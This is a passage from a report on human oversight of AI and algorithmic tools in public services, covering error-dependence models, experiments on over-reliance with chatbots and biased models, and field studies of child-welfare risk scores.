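| High | (1 + *k*)/2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

A 1980 draft of the handbook from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, gives the same miss rates, rounded. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) matches the formulas to the equations in the final version. Under high dependence, the second reviewer cuts missed errors by 45%, whereas a manager who assumed independence would expect a 90% cut.

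Choosing the level of dependence is a matter of judgement. According to the NRC draft, dependence increases as two tasks get closer in time and place, and as the people doing them become more alike in status, training and responsibility. An analyst in doubt should choose the higher level. When two inspectors walked round a plant without a checklist, Swain and Guttmann gave no credit for the second. They also gave no extra credit for making an inspector initial each item instead of ticking it, because "A mark is a mark." A second official who only adds his initials to a colleague's approval may also deserve almost no credit.

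A heavy caseload can raise every official's error rate. Kelly and Boring explain that such a pressure doesn't by itself make people dependent on each other. It does if it changes how they behave together, for example if hurried officials start deferring to whoever looked at the file first.

Hiding the first decision from the second reviewer should make the two checks less dependent on each other. The consultancy Human Reliability (2024) contrasts this independent double check with a "primed" one, in which one checker passes on information that can bias the other. It also cites a 2020 systematic review by Koyama and colleagues, which found insufficient evidence that double checking medicines led to fewer administration errors than single checking. Hospitals have relied widely on double checking without good evidence that it works, though the review doesn't show that a second check is useless.

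The THERP numbers have a weak basis. The NRC draft calls them interim values and describes an earlier scheme that put high dependence three-quarters of the way to complete dependence instead of halfway. Under that scheme, about 7.8% of errors would get past both reviewers. Yang and Park found no documented technical basis for the final values, which analysts have used unchanged for more than four decades.

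One study tried to estimate dependence from the mistakes of student operators starting up a simulated reactor. On a scale from 0% (independence) to 100% (complete dependence), its estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from about 20% to 100%. If two reviewers each miss 10% of errors, that range would mean that between 2.8% and 10% of errors get past both. But each estimate comes from only one or two trials in which both actions failed, and the same person performed both actions, so the estimates are a loose guide to how two colleagues behave. The NRC has since developed a different model, which accounts for how one person's failure changes the conditions for the next action.

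Even reviewers who never communicate can miss the same errors, because some errors are harder to see. Suppose 90% of wrong outputs are easy to catch and each reviewer misses 2% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each reviewer misses 82%. Each reviewer then misses 10% of all wrong outputs, and about 6.8% get past both, which is worse than THERP's figure for high dependence. The same problem arises in software engineering, where, according to *Reasoning about the Reliability*, a paper on systems with two diverse channels, experiments have shown that engineers can't assume such channels fail independently, so multiplying their failure rates gives too low a figure.

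Dependence also affects a department with only one reviewer. An official who gets 5% of payments wrong when working alone may not catch 95% of the tool's errors, because she has already seen the tool's answer and the payments that confuse the tool may also confuse people. THERP's formula for high dependence would give her a catch rate of 47.5%, although it was designed for human actions, not software.

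### What the reviewer can see

Even a careful reviewer can't catch an error that leaves no sign in the material they see. In the NRC draft, Swain and Guttmann give the example of a firm that prepares tax returns. If a customer provides a false but believable record of expenses, the firm can't check it, and the error ends up in the return. Comparing the firm's return with one the customer prepared separately could expose arithmetic errors.

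The same example shows why repeating a check may achieve little. Someone who adds a column of figures from top to bottom, and then adds it again in the same way, will probably repeat any mistake. Adding from the bottom up is better, though they can still misread a 3 as an 8 both times. Waiting a day helps with arithmetic because they will have forgotten their working, but they will probably misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way again.

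An official who sees only the label "regular monthly earnings" and the figure £900 is in the tax firm's position. He could question a monthly salary of £90,000, but £900 is believable. He would need the bank statements to catch the error, or the former employer's records if the holiday pay had arrived in three instalments.

Gaube and colleagues say that effective error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. In a hypothetical set of 500 wrong outputs, 300 might leave some sign in the file. Officials might notice 240 of those but correct only 216, because the system blocks the other 24 corrections. The catch rate is then 43%. Replacing these officials with people who noticed every visible error would raise it to 54% at most, since 200 errors would remain invisible and the system would still block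 one correction in ten.

Seeing several cases together can reveal errors that a single case would not. In the draft's calibration example, a technician sets up his test equipment wrongly, so the first instrument seems to need adjusting, and he adjusts it. Swain and Guttmann judged that when the second also seemed to need adjusting, he would become suspicious nine times in ten and recheck his equipment. A benefits official might likewise notice if five employees of one company all had odd payments in the same week, but only if the department sent him all five cases.

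### Cases that nobody reviews

Many departments plan to review only some outputs, such as those in which the tool has low confidence. The catch rate for everything else is zero. If a share *g* of the wrong outputs and a share *h* of the correct ones reach a reviewer, the formula becomes:

**Final errors = *N*[*e*(1 − *gc*) + (1 − *e*)*hf*]**

Good routing can make review more useful. The official in the earlier example turned 500 errors into 535 by reviewing all 10,000 cases. If the department sent him only 2,000 cases, containing 300 of the errors, then at the same rates he would correct 150 errors and spoil 51 correct outputs, leaving 401 errors across all 10,000 cases. He could also spend five times as long on each case he reviewed.

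Even a perfect reviewer can't catch errors in cases that aren't sent for review. Yorke had GPT-4o sort parliamentary questions by topic. She didn't test any reviewers, but her accuracy figures are enough to calculate the best result they could have achieved. An error here means a label that differs from the one human coders chose, which could itself be wrong.

| Setup | Questions flagged, of 1,200 | Errors before review | Errors after perfect review of flagged questions |
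|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 432 | 365 | 126 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 11 | 378 | 372 |

Both setups used the same flagging rule and had almost the same accuracy. Perfect review would have lowered the error rate to 10.5% in the default setup, but only to 31% in the other. The difference may come partly from Yorke's scoring method, so a department would need to check its own scores before copying the rule.

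Another approach is to run several versions of a tool and review the cases on which they disagree. In Yorke's experiment, the eight versions all gave the same label to 908 questions and disagreed on 291. Correcting every error in those 291 would still have left 191 errors among the 908, where the shared label differed from the human coders' label. All eight versions used the same model, so they shared many of its mistakes, as two reviewers with the same training might.

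Reviewing only flagged cases can't show how many errors a department's routing misses, so the department also has to review some unflagged cases, preferably a random sample.

### Values the formula needs

The formula's result depends heavily on *c* and *f*, whose real values must come from elsewhere. For a tool with a 5% error rate, an optimistic department might guess a catch rate of 90% and a false override rate of 0.5%, which gives a final error rate of about 1%. A pessimistic department might guess 30% and 5%, which gives about 8%. Neither guess is absurd, and the tool's own accuracy figures can't show which is closer to the truth.

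A single pair of values may also hide large differences between claimants. If one error in ten affected people with irregular pay, an overall catch rate of 50% could mean that officials caught only 5% of those errors and 55% of the errors affecting people with a monthly salary.

Re-examining ordinary files is a slow way to estimate the share of errors that officials catch when errors are rare. With an error rate of 2%, a sample of 500 cases would contain about ten errors. If officials had caught five of the ten, the usual 95% confidence interval for the catch rate would run from 19% to 81%.

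## Controlled experiments on officials and other reviewers

In an experiment, researchers decide in advance which outputs will be wrong, so they don't have to search ordinary files for rare errors. They can also randomly assign participants to see advice from a tool, advice from a person or no advice, which makes it easier to tell what caused a difference between the groups. The drawback is that participants know they are in a study and their decisions don't affect real claimants.

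### Deferring to an algorithm or to an expert

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants imagined they sat on a school board that had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting her future performance. The researchers told everyone the score was 95% accurate. They told a randomly chosen group that a machine-learning algorithm had produced it and the rest that consultants had.

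The score and the written evaluation always conflicted. One teacher scored 4 and the others scored 6 and 8, but one of the two higher-scoring teachers had the worst written evaluation. A participant who dismissed the teacher who scored 4 was therefore following the score despite the other evidence.

| Study | Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the experts' score |
|---|---|---|---|
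| February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The differences among citizens could easily be due to chance. Together, the first two studies are consistent with anything from about two percentage points less deference to the algorithm to about four points more, so they rule out a large effect but not a modest one.

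Civil servants were less likely to follow the algorithm's advice than the experts' advice, with odds about half as high (odds ratio 0.54, 95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.83). They took the survey weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which tax officials had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. Among the 498 who hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap was smaller (6.9% against 8.8%) and could be due to chance. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc therefore think the result was mostly a reaction to the scandal.

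They report finding no automation bias, but they tested only whether people defer to a machine more than to a person giving the same advice, which is a narrower question than over-reliance. If 80% of both groups had followed the advice, the comparison would still have shown no extra deference to the algorithm. A department would still have a serious problem, because most of its officials would be accepting doubtful advice whatever its source.

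About nine in ten participants rejected the score. The teachers were invented, so nobody can say whether rejecting it was right, but if the score really was 95% accurate, many of those participants were under-relying on it. They also had an easier task than the official in the invented benefits case, because the conflicting evidence was in the same table as the score and he had to look for it in three months of bank statements.

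These results also predate the spread of chatbots. Only 21% of the citizens who saw the algorithm's score knew that public bodies used such tools, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warned that deference could grow as officials got used to systems that usually work. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) did find more trust in the machine in a recent study, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants discussed reasoning questions by text message with an adviser, and trusted a language model 83% of the time and another person 65% of the time. The human advisers had to make their own arguments, though, so participants may have trusted the model more because its arguments were better rather than because they defer more to machines.

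### Advice that matches a stereotype

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested for selective adherence, their term for following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. In the second and third studies, the teacher with the lowest score had either a typical Dutch surname or the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan background. The table shows how many participants of Dutch descent followed the score and dismissed her.

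| Participants and source of the score | Dutch surname | El Amrani |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens, algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Citizens, human experts | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, human experts | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Across both sources of the score, the algorithm and human experts, 12.3% of citizens followed the score against El Amrani and 8.6% followed it against a teacher with a Dutch name. The difference is statistically significant on the one-sided test the researchers had planned (p = 0.04), but not on an ordinary two-sided test (p = 0.08). Most of the difference came from people who thought human experts had produced the score. Among those who saw the algorithm's score, the gap was one percentage point.

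The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people are selective about when they follow algorithms in particular. American experiments by Green and Chen in 2019, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite, provide somewhat better evidence. In these, members of the public gave an algorithm more weight when it predicted high risk for a black defendant or low risk for a white one.

Civil servants did the opposite and were less likely to follow the score against El Amrani. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination, but also consider that they may have wanted to appear unprejudiced because their survey panel was linked to the government. The civil servants differed from the citizens in occupation and were surveyed at a different time, so it is unclear from the data whether the difference between the groups is lasting or temporary.

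The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, ran an experiment on discrimination, reported by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers against the clock and decide how much borrowed money to return. In summer 2023, a group of 1,411 human resources and banking professionals then chose between pairs of these people, as if hiring them or lending to them. Each professional made 12 choices and earned money according to how well one of the applicants they chose had done.

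About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest got advice from a model that used both, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the discriminatory model as much as the fair one. Those who decided without a model favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair model and became a preference for men with the discriminatory one. The discriminatory model also led professionals to discriminate against Italian applicants.

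Yet the participants followed neither model closely. Even when a model put one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always taking the advice. Their frequent overrides did not remove the discrimination, but a manager looking at a log of them might have seen independent judgement and concluded that the human check was working.

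It is debatable which of these choices were errors. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that people disagree about what counts as a fair outcome, which makes it hard to prove that an AI system biased the person overseeing it. The professionals also had a reason to follow the discriminatory model, because it was more accurate than the fair one on the researchers' data (91% against 85% for hiring). In follow-up interviews, 13 of them put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and asked for better guidance on when to override.

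The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. This conclusion seems fair for the kind of oversight tested here, in which people received a warning but no rule for acting on it.

### Deliberately wrong advice from a chatbot

Questions about benefit rules usually have a right answer, unlike school-board scores and much of the argument about fair hiring. For *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofits in Los Angeles between May and July 2025. These caseworkers help people apply for a dozen or more programmes, including SNAP, the US food-assistance scheme, but don't decide claims.

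Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about SNAP, such as whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. A control group of 31 answered without help, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had written every suggestion in advance, but the text appeared gradually, as if the chatbot were typing. Some caseworkers saw no wrong suggestions and others saw as many as 21.

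The control group got 49% of the questions right. Caseworkers scored 57% with a chatbot that was 53% to 73% accurate, 73% with one that was 80% to 93% accurate, and 76% with one that was at least 96% accurate. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, a summary of the same trial, reports an average improvement of 40%. That average depends heavily on which chatbots the researchers chose to simulate, since more than half of the assisted caseworkers saw a chatbot from the most accurate group.

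It also doesn't show what happened when a suggestion was wrong. To test this, Gosciak and colleagues used 35 questions that language models had gotten wrong. The table shows the share of these questions that caseworkers answered correctly.

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 easy | 75% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
| 11 medium | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% |
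| 20 hard | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |
| All 35 | 38% | 72.9% | 18.5% |

The last column shows the catch rate, which was 18.5% overall, slightly lower than caseworkers would have achieved by ignoring the chatbot and guessing. Their false override rate was 27.1%.

Under the formula for final errors, these two figures mean that a caseworker's review would leave fewer mistakes on these questions than the unreviewed chatbot only if the chatbot were wrong more than 59% of the time. On the four easy questions, the threshold is about 33%. The custom chatbot that inspired the study was wrong on about 15% of the study's questions, well below both thresholds.

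Not all of the missed errors were over-reliance. The researchers had asked participants not to use Google or other tools, so a caseworker who didn't know an obscure rule couldn't check it and could reasonably accept the suggestion. Over-reliance is clearer on the easy questions, which three-quarters of the control group answered correctly, compared with only about 30% of those who saw a wrong suggestion. This implies that the chatbot misled about six in ten of the people who would otherwise have been right, although the estimate is rough because there were only four easy questions.

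The same caseworkers also ignored good advice. On hard questions, they got only 65% right even when the chatbot's answers were always correct. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau" and attribute it to a lack of trust.

The caseworkers may have been unable to tell good suggestions from bad ones. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its real accuracy (0.04). They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and their rate of agreement didn't differ significantly between good and bad chatbots. Caseworkers' accuracy was only weakly related to their years of experience, so giving the review to a senior colleague might not help much.

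In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to outperform both when the person was better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The experiments dated from 2020 to 2023, so the average is weak evidence about current models. The pattern is still a concern because better models will outperform people on more tasks.

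Caseworkers did not catch most of the wrong suggestions in the trial, but this doesn't mean that a department should remove the caseworker. Caseworkers with any of the simulated chatbots did better on average than those without one, and caseworkers also talk to clients, which a multiple-choice test leaves out.

An experiment with public officials gives less direct evidence of the same problem. In *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context*, Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues (2025) tested tools based on GPT-4o with 143 staff at the Central Bank of Ireland. On questions about insurers' reports, staff with the tool scored 17% higher for quality and finished in 33 minutes instead of 50. On questions about a large insurance dataset, staff with the tool scored lower than those without it (32.3 out of 40, compared with 36.5) and were not significantly faster.

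The lower score suggests that some staff submitted wrong answers from the tool. But Fitzpatrick and colleagues didn't report how often the tool was wrong, so nobody can calculate what share of its errors staff caught. The control group also worked from a spreadsheet with ready-made pivot tables, which may have suited the task better than the tool did.

Staff may have made errors of omission in the reports task. Those with the tool did well when the answer was in one section of a report, but worse when a good answer required information from throughout it. A tool that returns one relevant passage doesn't show whether the report contains others.

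### What feedback can and can't teach

Of the possible remedies, feedback has the clearest recent results. Jones and colleagues had participants answer 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with a language model for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, the researchers instructed the model to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how often people trusted the model that always argued for the right answer and the one that never did.

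| | Assistant with a record of right answers | Assistant with a record of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the assistant that had always been wrong was at least as persuasive as the one that had always been right. Feedback reduced reliance on the bad assistant by 27 percentage points and raised reliance on the good one by 29, so it reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance.

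But participants were learning to trust particular assistants rather than particular answers. In the fifth conversation, the researchers had some of the previously reliable assistants argue for the wrong answer. In the first experiment, these assistants moved participants' confidence about 46 points towards the wrong answer, compared with an average shift of 45 points for all the previously reliable assistants, right or wrong. False arguments from assistants with a good record were about as convincing as true ones, although only 24 people were in the group that heard a false one.

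Feedback might therefore help a department's staff notice that a tool is bad, but do little to help them catch a good tool's occasional mistakes. It is also hard to provide, because a department can give prompt feedback only on cases whose answers it already knows. Students in an experiment can see the right answer within seconds, but a benefits official may never hear that an award was wrong.

Feedback doesn't always reduce under-reliance. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe a 2019 experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues on predicting reoffending. An algorithm's predictions didn't significantly change participants' decisions, even when the researchers told them how accurate the algorithm was or paid them for correct answers.

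### Other remedies

One popular suggestion is to make officials decide before they see the tool's output. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, every participant answered all 30 questions and rated their confidence before any conversation with the assistant. Without feedback, the consistently wrong assistant still persuaded them almost half the time. Answering first might be better than seeing the advice straight away, but the experiments had no group that saw the advice before answering.

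In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several designs that forced people to think, including one that required a decision before the AI's suggestion appeared. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a department that chose its interface by staff satisfaction would probably reject them. The designs also worked better for people who enjoy effortful thinking. Jones and colleagues similarly found that such people were best at resisting the model's arguments.

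Explanations have often failed to reduce over-reliance. In experiments that Gagan Bansal and colleagues published in 2021, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw how much each characteristic had raised or lowered an applicant's grade. With the discriminatory model, they could see on the screen that being a man had raised the grade, but they followed that model as much as the fair one.

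Language models make this harder because they explain almost every answer. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that fluent explanations make a model's advice seem more credible. Jones and colleagues found that a conversation was substantially more persuasive than a hint that only named the answer.

An exact quotation from the rules might work better, because a caseworker can check it. Gosciak and colleagues recommend such quotations and are testing whether they improve accuracy. They note earlier research in which citations raised people's reported trust in a chatbot. Higher trust is a benefit only if the citations also help people notice wrong answers.

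Gosciak and colleagues report that earlier studies found limited evidence that warnings work, and caution that warnings may also reduce trust in accurate suggestions. Even a small loss of trust matters with an accurate tool, because it produces far more correct outputs than wrong ones. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, a warning about discrimination didn't make professionals follow the biased model less than the fair one. But every user of the biased model received the warning, so the experiment can't show what they would have done without it.

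A department could also tell officials how accurate the tool is, or show a confidence score for each output. The Dutch participants knew that their score was supposedly 95% accurate, and most disregarded it. Confidence scores vary from case to case, so they could direct attention to doubtful outputs. Gosciak and colleagues caution that these scores may not improve accuracy when people and language models make similar mistakes.

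In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that students on a simulated flight task made fewer errors of omission and commission when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. What officials are accountable for probably matters. The professionals who spoke to the Joint Research Centre felt answerable to their employers, which made them less willing to challenge their employers' guidelines. An official judged on how many cases they clear each day has a reason to approve outputs quickly.

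There is less evidence on training and extra time. Parasuraman and Manzey based their doubts about training on older forms of automation, and none of the recent experiments above compared trained and untrained reviewers. The caseworkers in Los Angeles took a median of 37 seconds per question with a suggestion and 38 seconds without one. They had more to read with a suggestion, so they can't have done much extra checking. More time would help only if they used it and had the rules available. Participants in the study by Jones and colleagues had several minutes for each question, but they spent them talking to the assistant that was trying to persuade them.

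### How a test differs from a day's work

These experiments are short. Each Dutch participant made one decision, and the professionals in Italy and Germany made 12 each. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), 61 community health workers in India each completed four tasks on whether to trust a chatbot's advice. The Los Angeles trial came closest to a normal workload, with 45 questions, or about one day's cases for the official in the invented benefits office. No participant in these studies had used the same tool for six months while facing a queue of cases that grew whenever they stopped to check one.

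The stakes were also low. The professionals earned about €4 to €6 on average from their choices, and the caseworkers' answers affected no client. Real consequences might make people more careful, so the experiments could understate how many errors officials catch. About 37% of the caseworkers failed a demanding attention check. Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the main analysis because caseworkers have many demands on their attention at work. The results were similar without them.

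Multiple-choice questions make checking simpler than usual because each answer is either right or wrong and the correct one is on the screen. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that the complex text language models produce complicates the usual ways of measuring over-reliance. For example, a reply about a claimant's income might contain four correct statements and one false one, and an official might notice only some of the five. The chatbot behind the Los Angeles study answered 85% of a sample of questions correctly in multiple-choice form but only 76% when it had to write its own answers.

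Errors were also far more common than in most tools that a department would buy. The least accurate simulated chatbot was wrong on 21 of 45 questions. Frequent errors could make people more careful, and experiments would then overstate how many errors they catch at work. That doesn't seem to have happened in Los Angeles, where caseworkers agreed with inaccurate chatbots about as often as with accurate ones, perhaps because nobody told them which answers were wrong. But the trial provides little evidence about rare errors. Of the 51 caseworkers who saw a chatbot that was at least 96% accurate, 19 saw no errors. The other 32 saw one or two each, for a total of at most 64 wrong suggestions.

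## Evidence from tools in use in public services

Staff who use a tool at work handle real cases under real workloads, which the experiments could only imitate. However, nobody plants errors in real cases, so researchers rarely know which outputs were wrong. They have to rely on accidents, such as a fault that corrupts some of a tool's scores, or on an office giving the tool to only some staff. Both have happened at American child-protection hotlines, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate.

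### The faulty scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a risk score at its child welfare hotline in August 2016. A screener takes the call, looks up the family's records and runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which produces a score from 1 to 20. The first version made two predictions for each child: whether someone would report the child again within two years, and whether the child would go into foster care. It displayed the highest score for any child in the report. The screener recommended whether to investigate, and a supervisor decided. A foster-care score of 18 or more triggered a "mandatory" flag for investigation, but a supervisor could overrule it.

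In the tool's first year, a technical fault made some database queries return zeros instead of real values. Part of a family's history could therefore be left out of the calculation, and the screener would see the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores that screeners saw with the ones the tool should have shown. If screeners relied only on the displayed score, families with the same displayed score would be equally likely to be investigated, whether or not it was correct.

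| What the screen showed | What it should have shown | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 11 to 15 | A higher score | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | The same or a lower score | About 30% |
| Mandatory flag | All flagged cases, right or wrong | 66% |
| Mandatory flag | No flag | 57% |

The first two rows are the best field evidence that officials can recognise a wrong output. Screeners investigated families whose displayed scores were too low about twice as often as others with similar displayed scores. They had good reason to, since more than half of the underrated families they investigated went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others. Screeners were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale.

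The last two rows are weaker evidence than they look. Supervisors and screeners accepted 57% of the wrong flags, but the county investigated about 45% of all reports, so many of those families would have been investigated without a flag. The gap between 66% and 57% may also be chance. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a longer paper on the same fault, had only 41 wrongly flagged cases. If the 57% came from a similar number, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 42% to 72%.

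Many of the errors were also small. De-Arteaga and colleagues caution that the displayed score was usually equal or very close to the correct one and generally gave reasonable information. When the tool shows a 13 instead of a 15, for example, the screener has only a small error to catch.

Fogliato and colleagues also found that the fault did not affect families at random. They trained models to predict the size of the error from a family's data, and the models did substantially better than guessing. Families whose scores were too low may therefore have been riskier in ways that any screener would have noticed without considering the score. Screeners still did not follow the score blindly, but it is less clear how much they actively corrected its errors.

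The longer paper also reports weak evidence of over-reliance. The odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high for wrongly flagged families as for comparable families without a flag, and investigations of the wrongly flagged families seemed less likely to lead to services. With 41 cases, the first result did not meet the researchers' own strict threshold for statistical significance. But it suggests that staff who could disregard a wrong score had more trouble disregarding a wrong flag, which they needed a supervisor's approval to reject.

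These findings don't show how often screeners catch errors, because the "right" score is only the one the tool would have produced with correct data, and it is still a prediction. A screener who ignored a correctly calculated score of 19 because the child had moved in with a grandmother might have made a better decision than one based on the score, but the comparison would count it as a departure from a correct output.

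The screeners did better than the Los Angeles caseworkers, who caught fewer than one in five wrong suggestions from their simulated chatbot. This may be because the screeners still had the phone call and the original records, which De-Arteaga and colleagues point out contained the correct values. Many had also learned the job before the tool arrived. It's unclear whether people who start the job with the tool will read the records as well as these screeners did.

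### Scores in the morning, none in the afternoon

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States that introduced a similar score in December 2021. Teams of up to three caseworkers and a supervisor discuss as many as four reports in an hour. Because of a limit in the county's case-management system, morning teams could see the score and afternoon teams could not. This split is close to an experiment if the morning and afternoon teams and their cases are otherwise alike.

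The risk score had modest effects on teams' decisions. Teams that used it investigated fewer low- and medium-risk reports and sent more low-risk families to an informal assessment instead of a formal investigation. It did not detectably change how often they investigated high-risk reports. The effects faded over time, even though teams consulted the score more often.

Even these effects are uncertain. The dataset has about 130,000 observations, each pairing a child with a report, but the main regressions use only 6,845. In the regression with the most controls, the additional fall in investigations was about 7 percentage points in each of the two bands, and neither estimate is statistically significant at the 5% level. The paper's abstract describes a comparison of mornings and afternoons before and after the tool arrived, but according to the limitations section, unreliable timestamps made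 this comparison impossible.

The remaining comparison is between mornings and afternoons after the launch, which also differed in other ways. Morning teams investigated 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, a difference in the opposite direction from the regression results. Vaithianathan's research centre also helped to develop a similar tool for another county, so an independent replication would be useful.

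A smaller test in the paper bears more directly on over-reliance. The screen showed each score in a colour, from green to red, and Haim and Vaithianathan compared families just below a colour boundary with families just above it. At most boundaries the colour made no difference, but crossing from orange to red raised both the share of families investigated and the share sent to a formal investigation. Those teams seem to have responded to the colour, since the families' predicted risks were almost identical on either side of the boundary.

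Grimon and Mills used a stronger design, a randomised trial. They gave child-protection workers in Larimer County, Colorado, access to a risk score for some reports and not others. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) reports that access to the score reduced the number of children who went to hospital with injuries. Yet when workers had the score, they were less likely to investigate families it rated as high risk and more likely to investigate those it rated as low risk.

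This surprising result gives reason to doubt that a human check can be judged by how often people agree with the tool. A manager who looked only at agreement would have concluded that staff were misusing the score, even though fewer children were getting hurt. Rittenhouse and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign that the score let screeners concentrate on other important features of the allegations.

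### Caseworkers who kept their first decision

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts of filmed meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, to examine what workers said when they saw a risk score, which statistics on decisions can't show. The meetings covered 207 reports, and the county randomly chose which teams could see a score. Those teams discussed the report and reached a view before opening the score, which predicted the risk that a child would be removed from home within two years.

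The researchers found two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, the team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse because it lacked crucial details. A score of 16 prompted a caseworker to point out that nobody had ruled out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, a score of 20 led the team to contact colleagues who were already reviewing an earlier report about the same child. Across the sample, scores were not significantly associated with decisions.

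When a score didn't match their own view, caseworkers looked for reasons why the tool might be wrong. The researchers never saw anyone question a score they agreed with; caseworkers just noted the agreement and moved on. Caseworkers paid little attention to scores in the middle of the range, which one of them called "useless".

Some of the reasons were good. The tool had no information about the current allegation, so its score could not reflect a child's injury or the parents' recent separation. Teams also knew when a family was already seeing a social worker. Other reasons were guesses. Caseworkers assumed that a parent's criminal record had raised the score, although this tool did not use those records. Everyone had attended three hours of training, but some admitted that they hadn't read the materials.

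Some of this was probably under-reliance. But a score of 20, the highest possible, meant a 35% chance that the child would be removed from home within two years. Because the score was only a probability, a team that declined to investigate after seeing a 20 was not rejecting a correct answer. The law also required a decision about the present allegation, whereas the tool predicted future removal.

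It is more troubling that teams uncritically accept scores that match their own judgment. Suppose a team misjudges a report as harmless and the tool, which doesn't use the allegation, gives the family a low score of 2. The team will feel reassured by a number that contains no information about the allegation. An override log wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the team didn't override the score.

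The study has limits. Only some of the 207 reports came with a score, the caseworkers knew that researchers were filming them, and the recordings date from soon after the tool's introduction. Staff who had used the tool for years might disagree with its scores less often.

### Agreeing without trusting

Allegheny's staff had used their tool for about that long when Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors there for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022). Their findings confirmed much of what the study of the faulty scores had suggested. In one case, staff overrode a score that seemed high mainly because the records linked the child to her father, who was in jail and had no contact with her. In others, separated parents kept reporting each other, and each call could raise the score even though the danger to the child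 hadn't changed.

Several workers also said in the interviews that they sometimes agreed with the tool against their own judgement because they felt they had to, a reason that a study of decisions would not reveal. An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the mandatory flags. Nobody knew of an official limit, but workers believed that in some months they had overridden too many. One supervisor described helping screeners think through whether they had to assign a flagged case, because "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

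These workers thought the score was wrong and accepted it anyway. This is over-reliance but not automation bias, so training on automation bias would not help them.

Disagreeing with the tool also took more effort than agreeing. Allegheny's staff had to write an explanation to override a high-risk flag. The tool's designers had meant this requirement to encourage reflection, but staff found it tedious and rarely got a useful reply. Some said the replies they did get explained why the score had been right. Workers believed they disagreed with the tool less often than before, partly because they had given up on changing it. Participants in the Dutch workshops on Avola worried about a similar requirement, but only as a possibility.

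The county had told staff little about how the score worked, to keep them from manipulating it. Some staff experimented by leaving a relative out of the calculation to see how the score changed, and others bet informally on what a family's score would be. Their guesses were often right. One supervisor saw a score fall from 14 to 7 on a second run with no apparent change in the data. Distrust seems a reasonable response to that, although it would apply equally to the tool's correct scores.

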